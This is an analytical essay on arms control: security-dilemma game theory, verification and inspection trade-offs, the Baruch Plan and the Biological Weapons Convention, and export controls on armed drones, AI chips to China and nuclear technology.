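Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, contrasted relations between countries with life inside a country, where people can put bars on their windows without alarming anyone. Britain before 1914 needed a large navy to protect its shipping, but any navy large enough for that could also raid other countries' coasts and stop their trade. When Germany built a powerful fleet, the British saw a threat of invasion. Jervis thought a government made such fears worse when it assumed that rivals knew its own weapons were defensive, because it then took any objection as a sign of hostile plans.

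In Jervis's account, the severity of the dilemma depends on two variables. One is whether attack or defence has the advantage. Suppose defence has it, and each country can offset an extra dollar of the other's spending with 50 cents of its own. If one country spends another $1 billion, its rival responds with $500 million, the first country answers with $250 million, and the increases keep shrinking until they total about $2 billion. If attack has the advantage and offsetting each dollar takes $1.20, every response is larger than the one before.

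The other variable is whether countries can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. Forts can't be used to invade, so a country can usually build them without alarming its neighbours much. Tanks are harder to classify. German tanks broke through the French lines in 1940, but the French army might have stopped them if it had used its own tanks properly.

The security dilemma is worst when attack has the advantage and offensive and defensive weapons look alike. European leaders wrongly believed they were in roughly this situation before 1914. The dilemma almost disappears when defence has the advantage and defensive weapons are easy to recognise. If attack has the advantage but the weapons look different, peaceful states at least get some warning of an aggressor. Jervis thought most of history was closest to a world in which defence has the advantage but states cannot tell a rival's intentions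 from its weapons.

### Two games

Whether fear of cheating leads a state to arm depends on what it would gain by arming, which depends on what its rival does. Jervis cites a British army memorandum of 1903 about extending a railway towards the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Its author favoured building after considering what would happen if only Britain built a line, if only Russia did, and if both did, but he did not consider the possibility that neither would.

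Including that possibility, there are four outcomes. The table gives illustrative values for each in two games that Jervis uses, where higher numbers are better.

| Game | Both restrain | Arm alone | Both arm | Restrain alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Stag Hunt | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a state arms whatever its rival does. Arming raises its payoff from 3 to 5 if the rival complies with a ban and from 0 to 1 if the rival also arms, so its incentive to arm is stronger when the rival complies.

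This can change what a state does if arming is expensive. If arming costs a further 1.5, the state gains 0.5 by arming against a compliant rival and loses 0.5 by arming against an armed one. It arms only if it thinks the rival is more likely than not to comply. A credible ban therefore increases this state's demand for weapons, but the state arms to exploit its rival's compliance rather than to protect itself against cheating.

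In the Stag Hunt, a state does best if both sides restrain, and it arms only because it fears being unarmed against an armed rival. Suppose a state gets 4 if both restrain, 3 if it alone arms, 2 if both arm, and 0 if only its rival arms. If the rival complies with probability p, restraint is worth 4p on average and arming is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Restraint is better when p is more than two thirds.

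A state's expected gain from arming is p(arm alone − both restrain) + (1 − p)(both arm − restrain alone), where p is the probability that its rival restrains and each term in parentheses compares the state's payoffs from two outcomes. A higher p reduces this gain if arming is worth more against an armed rival than against an unarmed one, and increases it if arming is worth more against an unarmed rival. So a restriction that makes governments more confident in each other's restraint lowers demand among states that arm out of fear and raises it among states that arm for advantage. A restriction that makes them less confident has the opposite effects.

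In the Stag Hunt, a ban increases a fearful state's demand for weapons only if it reduces the rival's chance of restraint from above two thirds to below two thirds. It isn't enough that the state expects cheating. If the rival's chance of restraint is 30 per cent without the ban and 60 per cent with it, the state arms in both cases.

A ban could make a state more likely to arm if its rival might build the weapon in secret. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that the rival wants the weapon, and that without a ban it would build openly. A state that arms only when it sees its rival building would then arm 80 per cent of the time. Suppose also that under a ban, a rival that wants the weapon is as likely to build it in secret as to give up. The state cannot tell whether its rival is complying, and there is a 40 per cent chance that it is not. If the state finds that risk too high, it always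 arms. The ban has then raised the state's chance of arming from 80 to 100 per cent, though it has also cut the rival's from 80 to 40 per cent.

If the rival were only 60 per cent likely to want the weapon, the chance that it would comply with the ban would be 70 per cent, and the state would not arm. An unverified ban is therefore most likely to increase a fearful state's demand for the weapon when its rival very probably wants it, and even then the two states together may arm less.

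### How likely detection has to be

Verification, meaning how parties to an agreement check on each other, can deter cheating even in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose a state that catches its rival cheating arms too, so the cheater gets 1 instead of 5. If the chance of detection is d, cheating is worth 5 − 4d on average, and complying is worth 3. Cheating has no advantage once d reaches one half.

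Inspectors can therefore miss some cheats, but they have to catch the rest early. If a detected cheat keeps its advantage for the first quarter of the period before the other side catches up, the chance of detection has to be two thirds to cancel the expected gain from cheating. If it keeps the advantage for half the period, even certain detection only just cancels the gain. This is why arms controllers worry about breakout, in which a state moves from compliance to a usable forbidden capability before others can respond.

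The other side also has to respond to the cheating it detects. If governments act on only 60 per cent of detected cheating, the chance of detection has to be 83 per cent for half of all cheating to draw a response. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that the US government is typically reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process, and that it keeps complying with agreements long after its opponents have stopped.

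This complaint has some merit, but a slow response is not always a failure. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, where the 1972 treaty on missile defences forbade it. The United States protested for years but stayed in the treaty. In 1989 the Soviet government admitted the violation and agreed to take down the radar, which had never gone into operation.

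Retaliation has been much more reliable in wartime. Lamberth and Scharre's *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* cites James Morrow's study of 48 wars between 1900 and 1991, which found that when one side violated the laws of war, the other almost always did too. But a country usually knows when an enemy has gassed its troops or bombed its cities, while it may never learn that a rival is stockpiling weapons.

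### What inspectors also learn

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, use a formal model to show that if inspectors learned only whether a state was complying, the state could admit enough of them to make cheating pointless, however tempting the weapon. Both sides would then save the cost of arming, so fear of cheating can't by itself explain why states agree to so few limits.

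Their explanation is that inspectors also learn things that would be useful in a war, such as where a base is weakly defended. Inspection has to reveal enough to reassure the other side, but not so much that the other side would rather use the information than keep the agreement.

The Prisoner's Dilemma can illustrate how inspections that deter cheating can also give the inspecting state a reason to break the agreement. Let d be the chance that inspectors detect cheating, which must be at least one half to deter it. Keeping the agreement is worth 3 to the inspecting state. If it breaks the agreement openly and both sides arm, it gets 1 plus the value of what its inspectors have learned. Suppose that value is 3d, since better inspection yields more useful secrets. The state then gains by breaking the agreement only if d is above two thirds, so an agreement is possible when d is between one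 half and two thirds. If the secrets are worth 5d, the state gains by breaking the agreement once d is above two fifths, which is below the level needed to deter cheating, so no agreement is possible.

Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in several negotiations. Between the world wars, Britain opposed the inspections that limits on armies and air forces would have required. The Admiralty warned that some stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low, which was acceptable only as long as other countries didn't know. The limits on battleships described in the previous section avoided this problem because spies and journalists could watch battleships being built.

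Iraq had suspended its chemical, biological and nuclear programmes by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspectors at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the offices of the agency responsible for both guarding him and hiding the weapons programmes. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and was supporting attempts to overthrow him, so he had good reason to keep inspectors out of those places. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

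Coe and Vaynman conclude that without the trade-off there would have been no war. That seems too strong, because some American officials wanted Saddam gone whatever weapons he had. But the case does show how a state can fail to prove its innocence and its rival can act on a false suspicion.

Narrower inspections can sometimes ease the trade-off between verifying compliance and protecting military secrets. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere" to verify a ban on intermediate-range missiles, then realised it couldn't accept Soviet inspectors in its own factories on those terms. Negotiators eventually settled on narrower inspections for the 1987 treaty. At one Soviet missile plant, the Americans could use a sensor that identified banned missiles as they left without revealing the details of permitted ones.

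Almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries went on the arms races that Coe and Vaynman examine. The trade-off is therefore important if they are right about those races, though we can't tell from this figure how much of the spending an agreement would have prevented. The records of what Soviet officials feared are also thinner than the American ones, and officials who dislike a treaty may find it convenient to cite espionage.

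### Weapons that look like civilian goods

Inspection is especially difficult for dual-use technology. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) examined 24 technologies that states have turned into weapons. They assessed how easy it is to tell each technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use it. Inspectors have to look more closely when the uses are hard to tell apart, and a close look reveals more secrets unrelated to the agreement when the technology is widely used.

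| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to recognise** | Long-range missiles after 1970: several agreements | Warships and aircraft: agreements that rely on spying or restricted inspections |
| **Military use hard to recognise** | Nuclear fuel production: an agreement with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, recent drones and modern biotechnology: almost no agreements |

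Vaynman and Volpe describe a "dead zone" for arms control, where a technology's military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart and inspecting it would reveal too much about a country's other forces. In the 1970s and 1980s, the United States and the Soviet Union tried three times to limit anti-satellite weapons and failed. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it, and Soviet negotiators kept asking to count the American space shuttle as a weapon. Nuclear plants also have both civilian and military uses, but countries accept inspectors in them because inspecting a reactor reveals little about the rest of their armed forces.

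Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone too, and suggest that governments regulate how armed forces behave rather than what they own. Their theory fits the record well, but the dead zone contains only five technologies, one of which is motor vehicles, which few governments probably ever wanted to ban. The causes of particular agreements are also open to dispute. Coe and Vaynman credit satellites with making the missile limits of 1972 possible. Vaynman and Volpe give more weight to the Soviet Union's shift toward underground missile silos, which looked nothing like civilian launch pads.

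### The Baruch Plan

The most ambitious plan to prevent a nuclear arms race was never adopted. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, proposed that an international authority own or manage all dangerous nuclear activities, from uranium mines to reactors. The authority would inspect every country, and no permanent member of the Security Council could veto the punishment of a violator. Once the system was working, the United States, then the only country with nuclear weapons, would stop making them and dispose of its stock.

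Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. States would first ban nuclear weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, and would discuss controls at the same time or afterwards. At the end of December the commission voted ten to none for the American plan, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan needed Soviet consent to go further, and the Soviet Union never gave it.

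Each government proposed that the other accept limits first, at the risk of being the only one to do so. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to stop its programme and open its territory while the Americans still had about nine bombs and the knowledge to make more. Under Gromyko's plan, the Americans would have destroyed their bombs with no way of knowing whether a Soviet programme continued. President Truman wrote to Baruch that summer that the United States shouldn't throw away its gun until it was sure nobody else could arm.

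The transparency trade-off was also severe. Secrecy was one of the Soviet Union's main defences against atomic bombing. American planners relied heavily on captured German aerial photographs to find targets there, and inspectors would have given them much better maps. American officials came to have similar worries. In a 1951 report cited by Coe and Vaynman, the CIA warned that thorough inspections would make it harder for the Soviet Union to hide weapons but would also expose American secrets.

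The Baruch Plan shows how fear of cheating can prevent an agreement, but it is weak evidence that agreements increase demand for weapons. Stalin had ordered a crash programme in August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima and ten months before Baruch presented the plan. The first Soviet reactor started up five days before the vote on the plan, and the first Soviet bomb exploded in August 1949. Historians disagree about whether either side meant its offer seriously, but even if both did, there is little sign that the negotiations made the Soviet Union want the bomb more.

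### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Soviet biological weapons programme is much better evidence for the claim that restrictions backfire. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which took effect in 1975, bans states from developing, making or stockpiling germ weapons. The Soviet Union was one of the three governments that took custody of the treaty, yet at about the same time it began a huge expansion of its programme. Much of this was under Biopreparat, an organisation set up in 1973 and 1974 that posed as a civilian pharmaceutical company. By the late 1980s the programme employed tens of thousands of people and had plants that could produce anthrax by the ton.

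The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors. Violations were unlikely to be detected, and punishment was doubtful even when evidence appeared. In April 1979, anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The American government suspected this and raised the matter publicly in 1980. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat and kept to that story until President Yeltsin admitted the military's responsibility in 1992.

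President Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969, and the United States had destroyed its stocks by 1973, but many people in the Soviet programme thought this was a trick. Ken Alibek, who became deputy head of Biopreparat, later wrote that he believed in a hidden American programme until December 1991, when he toured the supposed weapons sites and found them abandoned or used for something else. The United States may have helped to create the fear that it was cheating. Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat, wrote in 2000 that American intelligence had used double agents to feed Moscow false reports of continued weapons work.

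But fear doesn't fully explain the programme. A government that wants to deter an attack has some reason to let its enemy know that it can retaliate, but Soviet leaders kept the whole programme secret. They also already had thousands of nuclear weapons to deter an attack. It is hard to know what the leaders who approved the expansion believed, because most of the testimony comes from scientists and managers whose superiors had good reason to tell them that the Americans were cheating too.

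The expansion also had domestic causes. Soviet biology had suffered badly under Trofim Lysenko, who rejected genetics and had political backing until the mid-1960s. In the early 1970s Yuri Ovchinnikov, a leading biochemist, urged the leadership to use the new molecular biology for weapons, and military money was a way to rebuild the field. Genetic engineering became practical in 1973. The American renunciation, the treaty and the scientific breakthrough all came within four years, so it is hard to separate their effects by timing alone.

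The Soviet Union also began a large secret programme to develop new nerve agents in the early 1970s, although no treaty banned states from making or stockpiling chemical weapons until the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993. It seems to have wanted more biological and chemical weapons at about the same time, even though it had promised to give up only the biological ones. This suggests that the biological programme would have grown without a treaty.

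The treaty probably influenced how the programme grew. It gave the Soviet government a reason to hide the work in civilian institutes. It may also have made the weapons more attractive, because a secret arsenal gives a bigger advantage when rivals have none, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma. But the Americans had given up their weapons more than two years before anyone signed the treaty, so most of that advantage didn't depend on the treaty. It failed to stop the expansion and may have contributed a little to it.

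The Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of running an illegal germ weapons programme and spent more on vaccines and protective equipment, but it did not restart the American offensive programme. It could do without one because nuclear weapons already gave the United States a means of retaliation, which made being the only side without germ weapons a relatively small disadvantage. A state with no such alternative might well have rearmed.

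Governments later tried to add inspections to the convention. After six years of negotiations, the United States rejected the draft in July 2001. American officials said it wouldn't catch cheats and would put defence research and companies' trade secrets at risk.

### How limits can reduce fear

In *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), the economist Thomas Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin made the best-known reply to the argument from cheating. They argued that enemies still share an interest in avoiding a war neither wants and in not paying for weapons that cancel each other out. Planners buy weapons for a war that may be years away, so they prepare for what the enemy might have by then. A limit that reduces what the enemy might have can therefore reduce what planners buy.

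An arms limit can reduce how much a country builds even if everyone expects some cheating. Suppose a planner thinks a rival could have anything from 200 to 1,000 missiles in five years, and prepares for 1,000. The two countries then agree on a limit of 400. If the planner thinks the rival could hide at most another 100, he has to prepare for only 500. Schelling and Halperin stressed that undetected cheating matters if it is large enough to change the outcome of a war. Coe and Vaynman similarly argue that a limit of 100 nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a total ban, because a few hidden bombs would matter less.

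Their argument holds only if governments buy weapons out of fear, and they don't always. In September 1961 American intelligence cut its estimate of Soviet long-range missile launchers to between 10 and 25, far below what it had feared. The United States still built a force of 1,000 Minuteman missiles, completed in 1967. A government may also want an arms limit for reasons that don't reassure its rival. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) describes how the Nixon administration pursued the 1972 treaty on missile defences for several reasons, including stability and American advantage.

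That treaty is still a good test of Schelling and Halperin's reply, because a country that expects its enemy to shoot down some of its missiles has a reason to build more. Both superpowers kept adding warheads after 1972, so limiting defences was not enough to stop the build-up. But neither built a nationwide missile defence while the treaty lasted, so neither had to buy weapons to overcome one.

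The United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. In March 2018 President Putin presented new nuclear weapons designed to evade missile defences, and said Russia had developed them because of the withdrawal. Some of the work dated back to Soviet times, and Putin had an interest in blaming Washington. But if the withdrawal was even part of the reason, ending a restriction increased the demand for weapons.

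## Refusing to sell: export controls and home production

Supply denial means refusing to sell a technology to a rival or to a class of buyers, usually through export controls. It doesn't require the rival's agreement or trust in the rival's promises, so people who expect cheating on treaties often prefer it. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that China would sign an AI treaty only to break it while the United States complied. They want the US government to deny China advanced chips, chipmaking tools and other inputs unilaterally. The usual objection is that a country that can't buy a technology will learn to make it.

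A refusal to sell can change how much the target wants the item, how much it invests in substitutes (made at home or bought from someone else), and what it can do a few years later. Suppose a country's firms want 100 units of computing power a year and buy 95 of them abroad, until the foreign supplier refuses to sell. Domestic factories can make at most 20 units, and smugglers bring in 10. The firms want foreign chips as much as before, domestic chipmakers have more orders than they can fill, and the country gets 30 units a year instead of 100.

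The longer-term result depends on whether domestic output grows faster than the firms' needs. If output grows by 40 per cent a year and needs stay at 100, domestic factories catch up in about five years, and the supplier has lost the firms' business to a new competitor. If needs also grow by 40 per cent a year, domestic output never covers more than a fifth of them.

### Armed drones

The Missile Technology Control Regime, begun in 1987, is a voluntary arrangement to limit the spread of missiles that can carry nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Its members, now 35 states, normally refuse to export any missile or drone that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. The rule treats drones like missiles because most drones in 1987 were built for one-way flights. By the 2010s the rule also covered the Reaper, an American drone that fires missiles and returns to base.

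Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann (2022), in *Who's prone to drone?*, studied which countries sought and obtained armed drones between 1994 and 2019. Until 2010, democracies and non-democracies didn't differ significantly. From 2011, non-democracies were significantly more likely to seek armed drones and to get them, which they attribute to China's entry into the export market. Security threats such as terrorism also mattered, and states seeking status were more likely to pursue the weapons.

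*China Has Made Drone Warfare Global*, an essay by the same researchers reprinted in Al Majalla, reports that only the United States, Britain and Israel had armed drones before 2011, and that 18 more countries acquired them by 2019. Eleven of the 18 bought from China, and only France bought from the United States. China isn't a member of the regime and describes its export models as falling just under the limit. It also attached fewer conditions to its sales than the United States, which required buyers to respect international law and not to use the drones unlawfully against their own people.

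American restraint in selling armed drones doesn't seem to have increased demand for them, though people often cite it as a restriction that backfired. If refusals had made non-democracies want drones more, the effect should have appeared while the United States was refusing and few others were selling. Instead, it appeared after China entered the market as a willing seller. According to ThePrint's report on the research, non-democracies were then more than four times as likely as democracies to pursue armed drones and more than eight times as likely to acquire them. Governments probably make less effort to get a weapon that nobody will sell them.

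American restraint probably meant that somewhat fewer countries had armed drones, but also that those countries were less democratic as a group and the United States had less influence over how they used the drones. The essay predicted that proliferation would speed up after the Trump administration loosened its reading of the rules in 2020, which implies that the old reading had slowed it. E-International Relations' *Kill Empowerment* also argues that relaxing the regime would probably put more drones on sale, and that the regime had helped China enter the market. Chinese drones were much cheaper, too, so some of their buyers would have chosen them even without the American restrictions.

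Turkey is a better example of refusal leading to home production. From about 2008 it asked for armed American drones to use against Kurdish militants, but Congress was unwilling to allow the sale. The Turkish company Baykar test-fired missiles from its own drone, the TB2, in 2015, and has since sold it to around 30 countries. When Canada suspended exports of the TB2's camera in 2020, a Turkish firm had a replacement within months. But Turkey had begun developing another large drone in 2004, so the refusals probably sped up a programme it already wanted.

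Home production can also take a long time. In 1992 the United States, citing the missile regime, imposed sanctions over a Russian deal to sell India's space agency rocket engines and the technology to make them. Russia then supplied engines without the technology. India started developing its own engine in 1994 and first flew one successfully in 2014. The refusal increased Indian investment but still delayed the capability by many years.

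Selling drones doesn't necessarily prevent home production either. Serbia and Pakistan both said they would use their purchases from China to start their own drone programmes, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Combat Drones Made in China Are Coming to a Conflict Near You*. A fair test of whether refusing to sell leads to home production would therefore compare countries that were refused with countries that could buy, since some of the buyers would have built drones too.

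The United States has now largely given up this form of restraint. In September 2025 the State Department announced that it would review drone exports as it reviews exports of fighter aircraft. *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales* (Kuramitsu, 2025) reports that this could allow Saudi Arabia to buy more than 100 Reapers, and that an American official presented the change as a way to beat Turkey and China in the market. CSIS's *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR* calls for more radical reform, arguing that the spread of American drones and missiles to selected countries is desirable. Others want to keep the rules, and the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025) notes that many consider them effective. The best evidence that they work is about missiles. Argentina, for example, gave up its Condor II missile in the early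 1990s after supplier states had obstructed the project and the United States had pressed for its cancellation.

China has started refusing to sell drone parts, particularly to Ukraine. RUSI (2025) describes production outside China as "slowly emerging", even though Ukraine plans to procure millions of drones. Even a country at war finds it hard to replace Chinese motors and magnets, which suggests that refusing to sell parts does not automatically lead the buyer to make its own.

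### AI chips from 2022 to 2026

In October 2022 the US government restricted exports to China of the most powerful AI chips and the machines for making advanced chips. Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market, designed slower versions for Chinese customers. A year later the government restricted those too, and Nvidia designed a still weaker chip, the H20. Navies did something similar when they built cruisers to the limits of the 1922 treaty. In 2026 ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million units, worth over $35 billion at list price, of another Nvidia product that fell below the limits, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*.

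Chinese firms bought heavily whenever they expected tighter rules. They reportedly ordered $5 billion of chips from Nvidia in the summer of 2023, and $16 billion of its H20 chips in the first three months of 2025. They would almost certainly have needed the chips anyway, so the expected rules probably affected the timing of their purchases more than the number of chips they wanted.

Purchases of chipmaking machines are harder to interpret. China's share of machine sales at ASML, the Dutch company that leads the field, rose from 8 per cent in early 2023 to 46 per cent that autumn, shortly before Dutch licensing rules took full effect. The share stayed high through much of 2024 instead of slumping, which suggests that Chinese buyers were not only stocking up before the rules. ASML said it was partly filling old orders, and China was also building many factories for simpler chips that the rules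 allowed.

Smuggling filled some of the gap. Tim Fist and Erich Grunewald estimated in 2025 that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand restricted AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is too wide to show much about the trend.

In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China. It reversed itself in July, and in August agreed to let Nvidia sell the chip in return for 15 per cent of the revenue. Howard Lutnick, the American commerce secretary, said the idea was to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology, which gave Beijing an obvious reason to reject the chip. Chinese regulators questioned Nvidia about alleged security flaws in the H20 and pressed companies not to buy it.

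The same thing happened with the H200, a much more powerful chip. President Trump agreed to its sale in December 2025, and the Commerce Department issued a rule in January 2026. The conditions included testing in the United States, a 25 per cent tariff, and a cap on shipments of half the quantity sold to American customers (Financial Express, *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*, 2026). Washington approved ten Chinese buyers, but Beijing restricted imports. By early November about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong, according to CNA's sources, while several large Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 each.

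AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of H200s and related chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, then stopped shipping them without explaining why. Those sales were about 2 per cent of its revenue. On 16 November the US government moved to limit chip sales to foreign data centres that plan to rent computing power to Chinese firms, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

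Chinese companies still badly wanted the chips. One of CNA's sources said that by the end of October a server with eight H200s was on offer in mainland China for more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000), around three times its price a year earlier. Beijing's limits must have caused much of the shortage, since so many of the same chips were sitting in Hong Kong. Neither government's restrictions had reduced the companies' demand for Nvidia chips, but Beijing was prepared to leave some of that demand unmet to develop Chinese alternatives.

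### Did the controls create China's AI-chip industry?

Critics of export controls say the policy gave Chinese chipmakers a protected market. Before 2022, a Chinese internet company had little reason to buy a slower domestic chip with unfamiliar software. Once it couldn't rely on Nvidia, it had to buy domestic chips and help fix their problems, and those sales paid for the next design. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said in October 2025 that the company's share of the Chinese market for advanced AI chips had fallen from 95 per cent to zero. In the first half of that year, the Chinese chipmaker Cambricon's revenue was more than 40 times that of a year earlier.

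The critics' argument still applies after a control is lifted. A buyer that the United States has cut off once knows it could be cut off again, so even permitted chips look risky. This would explain why Beijing turned away chips that Chinese companies wanted. The Trump administration has accepted part of the critics' case, since one of its officials defended H200 sales by saying they would strengthen "the American technology ecosystem".

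Defenders of the controls reply that China had decided on self-sufficiency long before they were imposed. It set up its first national chip fund in 2014, and a plan published in 2015 led to a widely cited target of producing 70 per cent of its chips at home by 2025. On this view, selling to China would have given its AI companies more computing power while the state went on funding Nvidia's competitors.

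The sizes of the national funds partly support the defenders. The first raised about 139 billion yuan in 2014, the second 204 billion in 2019 and the third 344 billion (around $47 billion) in 2024. If the percentage increase from the first to the second had been repeated, the third would have raised about 300 billion. By this crude comparison, only about an eighth of the third fund exceeds the earlier trend. But the second fund came after American action against the Chinese telecoms companies ZTE in 2018 and Huawei in 2019, so part of the earlier growth may also have been a reaction to controls.

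Defenders of the controls also argue that China remains short of computing power. Huawei planned to make about 600,000 units of its leading AI chip in 2026, and Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations estimated that its total output that year would provide about 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia's. Chinese factories were also less capable than Huawei's earlier production suggested, because a front company had obtained about two million of the main components from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his problem was the chip bans rather than money.

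Critics and defenders of the export controls can both be largely right, because the United States restricted chips and the machines used to make them, with different effects. The restrictions on chips gave Chinese chipmakers customers, but the restrictions on machines limited how many they could serve. So far the critics have the stronger case on private firms' investment, and the defenders on how much computing power China has. If Chinese chip output started to grow faster than Chinese needs, the critics would have the stronger case on computing power too.

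Ferguson thinks that China's AI industry can now sustain itself, and that the controls failed because they were weak and because American and European firms undermined them. If so, the critics are blaming export controls for the results of applying them half-heartedly. But leaks should have reduced the demand for Chinese chips, since a company that can get smuggled Nvidia chips needs Huawei's less. Weak enforcement therefore explains China's progress in AI models better than it explains the growth of its chipmakers.

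Monthly orders from Chinese companies that were free to choose their supplier would be the best evidence of whether export controls created the market for domestic chips. If they did, orders for those chips should have jumped after each new restriction and fallen when Nvidia's chips became available again. The H200 decision could have tested the second prediction in 2026, but Beijing limited imports, so companies could not choose freely.

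It would also help to compare AI chips with industrial robots and medical scanners, in which China wants to be self-sufficient but which the United States has mostly left uncontrolled. If state funding and domestic firms' market share grew as fast in those industries, Chinese policy would explain most of the growth in AI chips. It would be useful to know what Chinese officials had budgeted for 2025 before October 2022, and how many working chips Chinese factories make without stockpiled foreign parts.

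### Does cutting China off endanger Taiwan?

Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment*, by the technology analyst Ben Thompson, describes another way that denying China chips could backfire. China claims Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of its advanced chips. As long as China can buy those chips, it would lose part of its own supply if a war destroyed TSMC's factories. Cutting China off reduces that loss. Thompson argues that if AI also becomes decisive for military power and China can't have it, China has a reason to stop anyone else from having it, and that destroying the factories would be a relatively easy way to do so.

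The closest historical parallel is Japan in 1941. The United States supplied most of Japan's oil and cut off those sales that summer. Japan had stocks for less than two years, and in December it went to war with the United States and Britain, partly to seize the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies. Cutting off a country's supply can give it a reason to attack a place that produces what it needs, though Japan wanted the oil for itself.

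Let A be what China would lose if it could no longer get TSMC's chips, B what it would gain because its rivals lost them, and C every other cost of the attack, including the risk of war with the United States. An attack is worthwhile if B is greater than A + C. Suppose C is 100 and A is 20 without export controls and zero with them. The controls then change China's decision only if B is between 100 and 120. If AI becomes much more valuable, A grows and the range widens, so Thompson's argument is strongest in a future where AI is decisive.

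The effect is probably small at present. Chinese companies still buy many uncontrolled chips from TSMC for phones, cars and other products, and have recently provided about a tenth of its revenue, so the controls don't reduce A to zero. Destroying the Taiwanese factories also wouldn't deprive everyone else of AI. Existing chips would keep working, Samsung and Intel have advanced factories elsewhere, and TSMC's own production in Arizona is growing. A war over Taiwan would do China great harm even if TSMC didn't exist.

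Selling more chips might not keep A high either, because China has to accept them. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, and Beijing limited imports of it for much of 2026. Thompson could reply that earlier controls made Beijing distrust foreign suppliers, but reversing the controls now wouldn't necessarily restore trust. He also admits that selling chips would help America's adversaries develop autonomous weapons much sooner. A stronger Chinese military could lower C by more than the sales raised A.

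Thompson also gives no evidence, such as Chinese military writings or records of officials' discussions, that Chinese leaders see TSMC as a reason for restraint. Without such evidence, he has identified a real drawback of the controls but hasn't shown that they have made an attack likely.

### Nuclear suppliers, sanctions and the Khan network

The record of supply denial is much longer for nuclear technology. In 1974 India exploded a nuclear device using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main exporters responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which published common export rules in 1978. The US Congress also passed laws in 1976 and 1977 that cut off aid to countries trading in sensitive nuclear technologies.

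Nicholas Miller argued in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) that such threats worked better than they appear to. A government that depends on American trade or protection has a lot to lose, so it doesn't start a weapons programme once the threat is credible, and no sanction is imposed. The governments that go ahead are mostly those with little to lose, and sanctions rarely stop them. Counting only the sanctions that were imposed would therefore make the policy look like a failure even if it had deterred many countries.

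Miller tested this on countries around the world from 1950 to 2000. He found that after the late 1970s, when American threats became credible, states that depended heavily on the United States were less likely to start nuclear weapons programmes. He also examined South Korea and Taiwan, which had both begun work on a bomb. South Korea had arranged to buy a plutonium extraction plant from France. The United States threatened to withhold finance for a power reactor and warned that the alliance would suffer, and South Korea cancelled the purchase in early 1976.

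Miller's evidence is hard to interpret mainly because a country that relies on American protection has more to lose from sanctions but also less need for its own bomb. The Non-Proliferation Treaty was also gaining members in the same period. The South Korean case is easier to interpret, because the government wanted the plant and dropped it under a specific threat. It was deterred mainly by the prospect of losing other things it valued, so the case is better evidence for the effect of threatened sanctions than for that of supply denial alone.

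Pakistan is the leading counterexample. It decided to seek a bomb in 1972, after losing a war with India. France agreed to sell it a plutonium plant in 1976 but backed out in 1978 under American pressure. By then Pakistan had another route, uranium enrichment, because Abdul Qadeer Khan, a metallurgist who had worked for a Dutch firm in the enrichment industry, had come home with centrifuge designs and the names of suppliers. Pakistani agents bought parts from European companies, often choosing items that export rules didn't yet cover, and Pakistan could make weapons-grade uranium by the mid-1980s.

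Pakistan's demand came before the refusals, but the refusals encouraged it to put more effort into enrichment and to become expert at evading export controls. Khan's network then used that expertise to sell centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. The refusals therefore contributed to a nuclear black market, which is probably the worst side effect of any export control.

The network's customers were slow to turn the parts they bought into a working capability. Libya placed large orders from 1997 and even received a bomb design. When it gave up its programme in December 2003, two months after a ship was caught carrying centrifuge parts there, much of the equipment was still in boxes. Iran got its first designs and parts in 1987 and didn't announce that it had enriched any uranium until 2006. R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer, argued in 2014 that many countries could build simple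 centrifuges without foreign help. If he is right, export controls can delay but not stop a determined state with competent engineers.

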